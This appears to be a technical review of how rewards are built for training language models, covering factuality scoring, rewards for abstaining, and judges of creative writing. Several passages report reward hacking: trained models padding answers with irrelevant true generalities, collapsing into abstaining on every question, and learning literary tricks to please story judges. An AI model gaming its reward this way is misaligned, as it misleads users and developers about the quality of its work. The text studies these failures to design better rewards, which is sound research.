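*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes how the standard ways of splitting an answer into claims developed in three steps. FActScore, from 2023, breaks a text into atomic facts, each holding one piece of information. It splits "Lovelace, the daughter of Lord Byron, met Babbage in June 1833" into one claim about her father and another about the meeting. Its splitting procedure suits only biographies.

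SAFE, from 2024, works on other subjects too. It rewrites vague references, so that "She published notes on it" becomes a claim about Lovelace and the Analytical Engine, and it drops claims that are irrelevant to the prompt. VeriScore, also from 2024, criticizes this relevance check for discarding many verifiable claims. It extracts only verifiable claims, so it would skip "theirs was a remarkable friendship". It also reads the neighbouring sentences as it extracts, which makes the rewriting step unnecessary. But it has no relevance check, and the lack of one causes much of the trouble with factuality rewards.

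VeriScore then searches the web for each claim, whereas FActScore relied on Wikipedia. A language model labels each claim as supported or unsupported by the search results, and "unsupported" covers both claims that the results contradict and claims that they don't mention. This is in effect the faithfulness test described earlier, with the search results as the reference text, so a true claim counts against the answer if the results omit it.

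If an answer makes $T$ claims and $F$ of them are supported, its factual precision is $F/T$ and its detail level is $F$. The hallucination rate for long answers is usually one minus the precision.

This checking takes a lot of computation and time. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that scoring one answer with VeriScore took an average of 33 searches and over 330,000 language-model input tokens. The original VeriScore program takes about two minutes per answer, and reinforcement learning has to score thousands of answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the extraction, searches and verdicts in parallel, using 32 high-end GPUs for the checking alone. Chen, Asai and colleagues collected up to ten web pages per prompt before training, then compared each whole answer with the most relevant passages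 in one pass.

### Turning the counts into a number

Precision alone makes a bad reward, since an answer with one true claim scores 100%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{answer beats reference}]$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second term grows with the level of detail, but at a decreasing rate. The third adds $\mu$ if a language model judges the answer better than the starting model's answer to the same prompt. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1 regardless of these terms.

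Suppose one biography of Lovelace has 9 supported claims out of 10 and another has 30 out of 40. Without the third term, their rewards are:

| | 9 of 10 | 30 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | 0.818 | 0.732 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1.048 | 1.075 |

The short biography scores higher at $\lambda = 0$ and the long one at $\lambda = 0.1$, with the switch at about 0.076. The long biography contains ten unsupported claims and the short one contains one, so choosing $\lambda$ means deciding whether 21 more facts are worth nine more unsupported claims. The relevance term can also reverse the order. At $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the long biography scores 0.832 and the short one 0.818 if only the long one beats its reference.

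The formula also determines when it pays to add one more claim. With $\lambda = \mu = 0$, a claim that has probability $p$ of being supported raises the expected reward only if

$$\frac{F+p}{T+2} > \frac{F}{T+1} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

For the biography with 9 of 10, the new claim must be more than 82% likely to pass. Setting $\lambda = 0.1$ lowers that threshold to 73%. These thresholds are sensible as long as the claims are about Lovelace. But a claim such as "mathematicians study numbers" is almost certain to pass, so adding it raises the reward at any setting, and a model can keep raising its reward by padding its answers with safe generalities.

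Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw this happen in an early experiment. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that it had few details, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term is meant to prevent this.

Their main experiments started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it first on the most accurate of its own answers, then with the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives averages over six sets of fact-seeking prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

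| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
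| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward that had terms for precision and detail but not relevance produced the highest precision and the second-highest count of supported claims, but the lowest win rate, 36.9%. Its answers contained more statements that were true but general and less relevant to the question. A developer who looked only at the two factuality measures would have picked the version that readers would probably like least.

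Adding the relevance term to the precision reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 10.9 points. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose this version, with $\lambda = 0$, as their main model. They also tried DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer was more precise than the rejected one and about as long. This model reached nearly the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. Relevance played no part in choosing the pairs, so this isn't a clean comparison of DPO with GRPO. GRPO with the precision reward alone had a win rate of 43.5%, so about two thirds of the gap between DPO and the main model comes from the relevance term.

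No humans checked these answers. The evaluation used different models from those used in training, which makes it less likely that the policy merely learned the quirks of one checker. But training and evaluation followed the same general procedure, and neither filtered out irrelevant claims.

### Checklists and all-or-nothing scores

The log term counts true claims whether or not a reader needs them. To check for the needed ones, a developer must have a list of facts that a good answer should include. Li and colleagues build this list by sampling eight answers per prompt from the pretrained model, extracting the claims, and checking them against Wikipedia. They keep the supported claims and remove duplicates and unimportant items. During training, the reward measures how many checklist items an answer covers and how many it contradicts. A small model trained on the verified claims also scores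 the truth of every claim in the answer, so training needs no searches.

They varied the weights of these parts for a 14-billion-parameter model. LongWiki and Factory are two sets of factual prompts. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 100%.

| Reward | Recall, LongWiki | Precision, LongWiki | Win rate, Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.1% | 43.5% | – |
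| Checklist only | 67.8% | 42.4% | 81.5% |
| Half checklist, half truth score | 68.1% | 55.2% | 65.5% |
| Truth score only | 36.9% | 72.4% | 15.3% |

Training on the truth score alone made the model cautious, and the judge rarely preferred its answers. The mixed reward improved precision by 12 points without reducing recall. However, the checklist includes only facts that the pretrained model already tends to mention. A biography of Lovelace that focuses on the silk loom's punched cards and leaves out her parents would lose points for the omission and might gain none for the loom, so a checklist could push a model toward the standard account.

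Li and colleagues also tested adding the number of claims to a reward based on FActScore. On one set of prompts, this raised the win rate from 29.6% to 70.3%, whereas the detail term of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues lowered it when used without the relevance term. Responses from Li and colleagues' starting model contained far fewer facts than those from the pretrained model it was built on, so the extra claims may have added information that was missing. Rewarding detail probably helps when responses leave out facts the model has learned, but makes them worse when they already cover what is relevant.

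Chen, Asai and colleagues did the opposite and gave no partial credit. Their reward is 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved passages, and 0 otherwise. A claim that the passages don't mention doesn't lower the reward. They compared this with a reward equal to VeriScore's precision, again on Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval, in the fourth column, uses a language model to judge answers to general instructions.

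| Training | Incorrect claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The all-or-nothing reward reduced errors the most and left the other skills roughly unchanged. On biographies, claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model mostly removed incorrect claims.

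The VeriScore reward had no relevance term, so the comparison doesn't show that the all-or-nothing reward beats the full formula of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training when the score on any skill test fell by more than 10%, so they selected their result partly by using the same tests they report. The ten tests cover instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and programming, and none measures originality or variety.

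The reward also gives the model no incentive to say anything, because an extra claim can never raise it and an empty answer always passes. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims passes 60% of the time and one with 40 claims passes 13% of the time. Only the KL penalty keeps the policy's answers at a useful length. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.001 in one test, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 fixed this. They also tried giving partial credit for the share of claims without a contradiction, but the model then produced true but less relevant statements.

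### Scoring "I don't know"

Short answers are easier to check, because a question such as what year Lovelace first met Babbage has a known answer. It is harder to decide how to score a model that declines to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests encourage guessing because they give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under this scoring, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while admitting ignorance scores 0.

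They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. The penalty is 1 for $t = 0.5$, 3 for $t = 0.75$ (the paper prints 2, which corresponds to a target of two thirds) and 9 for $t = 0.9$. More generally, if the rewards are $c$ for a correct answer, $a$ for abstaining and $w$ for a wrong answer, a model that is right with probability $p$ does better by answering when

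$$p\,c + (1-p)\,w > a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{a-w}{c-w}$$

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on factual questions accompanied by retrieved documents, and varied only the reward for abstaining. A correct answer always earned +1 and a wrong one −1.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
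| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

The results changed in the direction the formula predicts. Raising the abstention reward from −1 to 0 halved the wrong answers and lowered the share of correct ones by 3.7 points. Raising it again to +0.5 lowered the share of correct answers by another 6.1 points and removed only 3.6 points of errors. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best setting, but their main score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also values an abstention at 0. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with +0.5 scores higher, by 51.6 to 49.2. The right setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer does in a given use.

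The all-or-nothing reward is an extreme case because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and so earns the same 1 as a correct answer. Answering never earns more than that, but here again the KL penalty keeps the model answering. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of lesser-known facts, and its accuracy on the ones it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The model had learned to withhold answers without losing knowledge, since its accuracy when Chen, Asai and colleagues required an answer to every question was 20.6%, against 20.2% before training.

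*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer can drive a model to abstain on every question. This happens because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the mean for its group. If a model gives seven wrong answers to a hard question and abstains once, the abstention scores above the mean, so training makes abstaining more likely. Early in training, groups with only wrong answers and abstentions outnumber the other groups that affect abstention, so most of the signal favours abstaining. Once the model always abstains, all rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and learning stops. In the run with the smallest batches, this happened within the early steps.

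A smaller reward for abstaining doesn't prevent this. In the example, the abstention's advantage is 2.65 whether its reward is 0 or −0.9, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

Gao and colleagues make the reward depend on the group instead. If at least one answer in the group is correct, the model evidently can answer the question, so both a wrong answer and an abstention get −1. If none is correct, abstaining gets +1. In a first stage, half of the training questions use a plain reward for correct answers, so that the model learns to recall what it knows before it learns to refuse. On the Natural Questions test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave these answers:

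| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| +1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Group-dependent reward | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

The new reward yields 7.8 points more correct answers than the fixed one, but also 5.2 points more errors. Its rate of correct answers is still 13.6 points below that of a model that always guesses. Its test of what the model knows is also crude. With groups of eight responses, a question that the model gets right one time in ten has a 57% chance of counting as known, and the reward then penalizes the model for declining to answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that three outcomes are too few for long answers, which can be partly right.

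Another method, KnowRL, gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 67%. Amatya and colleagues ran the training five times. In four runs, the refusal rate reached 97% to 100%. Only the fifth run combined the published learning rate with the recommended supervised stage beforehand, and its refusal rate stayed at 0.2%.

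They also tested the model that KnowRL's developers released, using 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its reported accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71% compared with the starting model, close to the published gain. But this measure counts only the questions a model answers. Refusals rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

### Five methods on a common benchmark

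Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five factuality methods, which had each used different models, data and measures: FLAME, KnowRL, the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, FactAlign, and FAITH. FactAlign uses SAFE to label whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable, then trains on those labels rather than on pairs of answers. FAITH uses repeated samples to estimate whether the model knows an answer, adds the estimate to the prompt, and rewards the model for acting accordingly.

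None of the five reproduced in full in the original set-ups. FLAME improved accuracy, but its helpfulness was well below the published figure. FactAlign's released model improved on its base, but a version retrained from a smaller model without the general-purpose data got worse. The gain from FAITH's reward shrank from 1.20 to 0.33 points.

For the common benchmark, Amatya and colleagues trained all five on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on the same biographies, general factual requests and short questions. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions.

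| Method | Supported claims per biography | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 40.3% |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 17.0% |

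No method gave a substantial gain over the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision because its biographies shrank from an average of 274 words to three. The method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had one small but statistically significant gain, of 1.7 points, on a score that combines relevant precision with the number of relevant claims.

This result is limited evidence against that method. Amatya and colleagues trained it for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published amount, and updated only a small set of added weights, whereas the original training changed the whole model. The reward barely rose, so the run doesn't show what happens when a policy learns to maximize it. Most of the drop in the TruthfulQA score came before the reward was in use, since the model scored 23.6% after its supervised stage. Each method was also run only once, on one 8-billion-parameter model. The benchmark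 does show that short, low-compute versions of these methods don't reliably improve a model that has already had ordinary post-training.

Amatya and colleagues also scored every method's answers with every method's reward, an analysis that depends less on the training budget. They found that the rewards mostly track length, format or brevity. FLAME's reward scored the starting model's answers higher than FLAME's own. The reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues scored its own model's answers higher because all the other answers failed the format check. KnowRL's fact check looks up Wikipedia pages by title, which works poorly for free-form requests, and KnowRL's answers grew longer and less precise.

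They also found that the model trained with the precision term padded its answers, as the formula predicts. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it said that it had no information and then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. An honest biography with 9 supported claims out of 10 would score 0.818. The relevance bonus, with $\mu = 0.1$, would raise that only to 0.918, which is still lower than the padded answer's score.

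It is less clear that training made the padding worse. About two fifths of the biographies from every method that gives long answers contain supported but irrelevant claims. Filtering out these claims lowers the starting model's precision by 6.8 points and the trained model's by only 4.1. On the general requests, the trained model loses more, 15.3 points compared with 12.7. The reward clearly gives credit for irrelevant claims, but 400 training steps may have been too few for the policy to exploit this much. Counting only relevant claims in $F$ would address the problem directly and restore the relevance check that VeriScore removed from SAFE.

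### How much the score depends on the checker

The choice of evidence changed the results more than the choice of training method. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the starting model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, and the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues moved from slightly below the starting model to significantly above it. Using a second judge changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA, although the large losses remained. Even with nothing changed, two runs of VeriScore extracted the same list of claims from fewer than half of the answers.

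Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. Restoring a relevance check would also add errors, because they confirmed 99% of the automatic filter's decisions to keep a claim as relevant but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

A reward built on these verdicts will therefore penalize many true claims, and probably little-known ones more often than well-known ones. Lovelace's date of birth is on thousands of web pages, while a detail from her letters about the silk loom may be on one that the search doesn't find. If the errors follow this pattern, a biography made of little-known facts will score worse than a conventional one that is no more accurate, and training will make the model's answers more conventional. None of these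 studies tested for this. A developer can do so by checking the rejected claims in the most original and most ordinary drafts by hand, then comparing how often the checker was wrong in each group.

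## Building a reward for creative quality

A checker can't look up whether one story is better than another the way it can look up whether Lovelace met Babbage in June 1833. A reward for creative writing therefore has to come from readers' judgments. The developer chooses whose judgments to collect and what kind of model to fit to them.

### Votes, edits and model judges

Crowd votes are the cheapest source of human preferences. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories for a shared prompt and vote on each other's work. Two stories for the same prompt form a preference pair, and the one with more votes counts as the chosen answer. The dataset has 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs, and all the test stories are from 2023 or later.

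Vote counts also reflect how long a story has been online. An earlier story may have more votes because it is better or because more people have seen it, so Fein and colleagues kept a pair only if the later story had more votes. They also required at least 10 votes per story and a vote gap of at least 25%. Longer stories still won 65% of the pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

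The filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A small Bradley–Terry model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy. With 1.03 million pairs that followed the timing rule but were not filtered by length, accuracy levelled off at 70%, and the model usually preferred the longer story. The best model trained on the filtered pairs reached 78%, though it was also larger. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes 73% of the time.

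No filter removes the forum's tastes. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. They also note that Reddit's users skew male and educated. A reward trained on these votes would probably score a Lovelace story with a punchline higher than a quiet one, even if the magazine editor wanted the quiet one.

To check the reward on new stories, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. They showed 46 crowd workers the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. The workers chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the other 41% of the time, while Claude did no better than chance. This is some evidence that the reward transfers to AI-written stories, but the margin is small given that the top and bottom of 64 stories should be the easiest pair to tell apart.

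Expert edits are another source of preference data. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) uses 1,282 paragraphs written by language models and then improved by expert writers. It treats each edited version as better than its original and also uses quality scores from 1 to 10. The resulting reward model averaged 74.3% accuracy on five test sets, compared with 60.5% for a leading general reward model and 40.9% for GPT-4o. On a test set pairing human and AI writing, GPT-4o agreed with the experts only 7.5% of the time because it nearly always chose the AI's text.

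The edit-trained model scored 99.8% on that same set but 51.0% on crowd votes, which is about chance. Some of its success probably comes from recognizing AI prose, since a commercial AI-text detector averaged 65.0% across the five sets. Still, its scores proved useful when nine professional writers ranked three versions of each of 100 passages. The edit that the reward model had picked from up to 20 candidates got an average rank of 1.58, ahead of a random edit (2.09) and the first draft (2.26). An individual writer agreed with the model 55% of the time when two scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

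However, editors usually keep a story's premise. An editor can cut the clichés from the hairpin story, but Lovelace will still free the wheel with a hairpin. Expert edits therefore provide much more information about prose than about the originality of ideas.

Language models can also judge creative quality without human labels. *POLARIS* (2026) gives the judge a detailed scoring guide whose criteria include predictability and cliché. It argues against trained reward models because they can become outdated as the policy's stories drift away from those the reward models were trained on.

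A model judge has its own biases, as GPT-4o's preference for AI text shows. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a panel of model judges preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs. Human readers preferred it in 43% to 63%, depending on the models compared. The readers barely agreed with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Training on the panel's verdicts would reward a nearly unanimous preference that human readers don't share.

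*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested whether judges favour predictable stories because post-training makes their own writing more predictable, and found almost no such shift in two model families. But when asked which story was more creative, every post-trained judge failed a basic competence check that the pretrained models passed. With scrambled text, some chose the same answer position each time. Before trusting a judge's verdicts, a developer can run a similar test by pairing good stories with scrambled ones.

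### When both stories are free of errors

Many preference pairs contain an answer with an obvious fault, so a reward model can do well on them without measuring style. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which was designed to exclude such pairs. Twenty language models wrote answers to prompts in 51 kinds of writing. The researchers discarded answers with serious grammatical errors, factual errors or clear departures from the prompt, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The benchmark includes only pairs where at least two of three annotators agreed on the better answer, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths were not too far apart. It contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

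Four standard reward models, which output a single score, averaged 52.7% accuracy on these pairs, and fourteen language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. The best generative reward model scored 81.8%. Since standard reward models reach about 95% on tests of safety, factual errors and instruction following, Ying and colleagues conclude that these models mainly detect errors.

If that is right, a general reward model is a poor source for the creativity score in a two-part reward. Much of its signal would repeat what the factuality score already measures, so giving it more weight for the magazine editor would make stories cleaner but not more original. Its labels would also be nearly useless for sound stories. At 52.7% accuracy, out of 100 labelled pairs, only about 5 more would push the policy in the right direction than in the wrong one. At LitBench's 78%, the difference would be 56.

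The contrast between standard and generative models is weaker than the averages suggest:

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Standard | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Standard | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | Standard | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | Standard | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
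| RM-R1-Qwen-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The 81.8% comes from one model in one language. In English, the other two generative models do no better than RM-Mistral. AceMath was built to score mathematics, and its English results are identical to those of Skywork-Gemma in seven of the eight genres, which is probably a copying error. The texts are also only loosely matched for length. In English, the chosen texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. A judge that favours long answers could score higher as a result.

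Bradley–Terry models reached 78% on LitBench after training on tens of thousands of story pairs, so they can learn at least one crowd's taste in fiction. This suggests a simpler possible explanation for the low scores, which is that general reward models do badly on sound stories mostly because their training data contain few comparisons between such stories.

### Whether a judge of fiction should reason first

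A generative reward model can give its verdict immediately or write out its reasoning first. Fein and colleagues found that their generative model scored 78% when it output only a verdict, but 72% when they trained it to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1. They suggest that the explanations add noise. The model may also have learned GPT-4.1's mistakes, since GPT-4.1 itself scored only 70% as a judge.

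Chakrabarty and colleagues trained by imitation and got the opposite result. A 70-billion-parameter model scored 57.6% when trained on verdicts alone and 67.3% when it also learned to write explanations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the explanations used for training, guided by examples from professional writers.

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) added reinforcement learning after the imitation stage. Their system, RLCS (Reinforcement Learning for Creative Storytelling), starts from over 4,000 pairs of story continuations that professional screenwriters had compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro analysed each pair in both orders. The researchers kept an analysis only if the verdict was the same both times and matched the screenwriter's, which left about 1,400 analyses for the reward model to imitate.

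Li, Lei and colleagues then used GRPO to train the model on the remaining pairs, plus others on which several strong models agreed. A correct verdict earned +1 and a wrong one −1, regardless of the reasoning. They multiplied these rewards by 1.5 for wrong verdicts given confidently and correct ones given hesitantly, and by 0.5 for correct verdicts given confidently, so that training focused on what the model had not yet mastered.

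Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared imitation with reinforcement learning more directly. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on LitBench, had it label story pairs, and trained smaller judges to predict its labels. The table compares the types of reward model across the four sets of experiments, each of which used different test pairs:

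| Test | Single score | Verdict only | Imitated reasoning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | 78% | 78% | 72% | – |
| WritingPreferenceBench, English | 47–63% | – | – | 57–82% |
| RLCS, 32B models | 54.1% | – | 63.1% | 68.3% |
| Labels from the 32B judge, 4B models | – | Below 83.2% | 64.7% | 83.2% |

Reasoning seems to help when training rewards it for leading to correct verdicts, but results are mixed when models learn to imitate reasoning. Single-score results range from near chance to 78%, so the data probably matter more than the type of model. Fein and colleagues had over ten times as many human comparisons as Li, Lei and colleagues, who trained their single-score baseline on labels from language models.

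A judge can reach a correct verdict through bad reasoning, because guessing between two stories is right half the time. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 12,000 human critiques to train a second model that lists the points a good critique should cover. The judge earns a bonus for covering them, but only if its verdict is correct. On a general preference dataset, this bonus reduced the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques from 25.8% to 17.1%. Compared with GRPO on verdicts alone, the full method also raised LitBench accuracy from 63.3% to 65.7% for a 4-billion-parameter judge and from 66.7% to 69.6% for a 12-billion-parameter one. These gains are modest, and plain DPO brought the larger judge to 69.3%.

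However, a more accurate judge doesn't always train a better policy. Raychev and colleagues used their judges to train policies that write stories. Reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but judges that gave only a verdict produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. The average gap between the policies' best ratings was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of comparisons.

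That result depends on which model rates the stories. The 32-billion-parameter judge that rated them also gives only verdicts, and it may favor the same stories as the smaller judges. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, the policies trained by verdict-only judges won 42, which is too close to an even split to show which policies are better. More convincing evidence comes from one reasoning judge, which produced a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than it did later in its training, at 82.3%. Developers with the budget should briefly train a trial policy with each candidate judge and ask people to compare the stories.

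### Using the judges to train a writer

GRPO needs a score for each story, while these judges compare two. In RLCS, one story from each group serves as a reference. The others get +1 if the judge prefers them to the reference and −1 if it doesn't. Li, Lei and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way, and human annotators compared its stories with others on 300 new prompts:

| Opponent | RLCS won | Tied | RLCS lost |
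|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Standard GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

In a further comparison that changed only the reward model, the policy trained with the generative judge won 62.7% of the time, which is good evidence that the judge itself helped. But the other reward model agreed with screenwriters on only 54.1% of pairs, so a well-trained Bradley–Terry model might have done much better.

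In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have the judge write its own criteria for each prompt. It might list atmosphere and a plot twist for a scary story, or warmth and brevity for a greeting card. They trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on LitBench and on 6,000 samples from Blessing, a dataset of Chinese greetings, and it reached 80.7% accuracy on LitBench. They didn't test the same judge with fixed criteria, so most of this accuracy may come from ordinary training on story pairs, which got Fein and colleagues to 78%.

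The policy's reward has three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{rel}} + R_{\text{struct}} + R_{\text{len}}$$

For $R_{\text{rel}}$, the judge compares each story with a randomly chosen one from the same group of six, and the story gets +2 for a win or −2 for a loss. This is a noisy measure of quality, because even if the judge ranks the stories consistently, the third-best loses to two of its five possible opponents and so has a 40% chance of getting the same reward as the worst. $R_{\text{struct}}$ subtracts 5 if the policy plans before writing a short piece or fails to plan before a long one. $R_{\text{len}}$ subtracts up to 5 if a long piece is too short or a short piece too long.

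The quality score can change the total reward by at most 4 points, so even the best story in the group can't make up for a planning mistake. Wei, Zhu and colleagues call the policy's ability to decide when to plan "emergent", but the reward directly penalizes the wrong choice. RLMR, another method for creative writing, also combines quality and constraint scores.

After this training, their 8-billion-parameter policy improved from 77.1 to 82.4 on WritingBench, a broad writing test, and from 73.7 to 80.8 in its literature and art category. The share of greetings rated excellent rose from 68.0% to 93.6%. A critic model assigns the WritingBench scores, so they are weaker evidence than the human comparisons for RLCS.

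Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, avoid much of the subjectivity by focusing on what the user asked for. They build preference pairs by dropping requirements from an instruction. If the instruction asks for a story about Lovelace told by Babbage's clerk, the rejected answer could be one written from a version that doesn't mention the clerk. Their benchmark, W²Bench, covers five categories of task and seven types of requirement, and tests how closely a reward model's ranking of answers matches a reference ranking. This gives clear labels at low cost. However, it rewards stories for meeting the requirements, and a story can meet them all with a plot readers have seen many times.

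### Tricks, repetition and language

A policy trained against a judge of fiction learns tricks for sounding literary. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists penalties added as such tricks appeared. At step 10, it added a penalty for dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself or goes in circles. At step 15, it added one for stray foreign characters and malformed words in the middle of sentences. By step 85, the policy was writing stories about whole invented societies that were transparent allegories for one emotional lesson.

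Repetition is harder for these judges to catch. In one run by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage began with the same line. When a judge compares two stories with the same opening, that opening doesn't favor either one, so the reward needs separate terms for novelty and variety.

A judge that works in one language may also do worse in another. The best model on WritingPreferenceBench scored 8.5 points lower in Chinese than in English, while the 14-billion-parameter generative model did equally well in both. Ying and colleagues found no consistent pattern across models and attribute the differences to imbalances in the models' training data. Their benchmark can't isolate the effect of culture, because the Chinese pairs had different annotators and prompts adapted to Chinese writing conventions.

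Some of the variation is probably noise. Standard reward models range from 18.2% to 81.8% on Chinese poetry, but nearly all of these scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the category contains only about eleven pairs. A developer who wants a reward for Chinese poetry needs enough judgments from Chinese readers that a single pair doesn't move the score by nine points.

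## Rewarding novelty and variety

Judges of story quality miss repetition, and training a model on their scores makes repetition more likely. Suppose Babbage's workshop is cut off by snow in half of the starting model's stories and by a flood in the other half, and 57% of readers prefer the snow. In the Bradley–Terry model, that majority corresponds to a reward lead of 0.3 points. With the penalty coefficient $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal policy writes about snow 95% of the time, although 43% of readers prefer the flood.

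Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that without the penalty, putting all the probability on one top-scoring answer is an optimal solution, even if other answers score just as high. A larger $\beta$ preserves more variety, but it also keeps the policy closer to the starting model, whose answers people like less.

### Where the variety disappears

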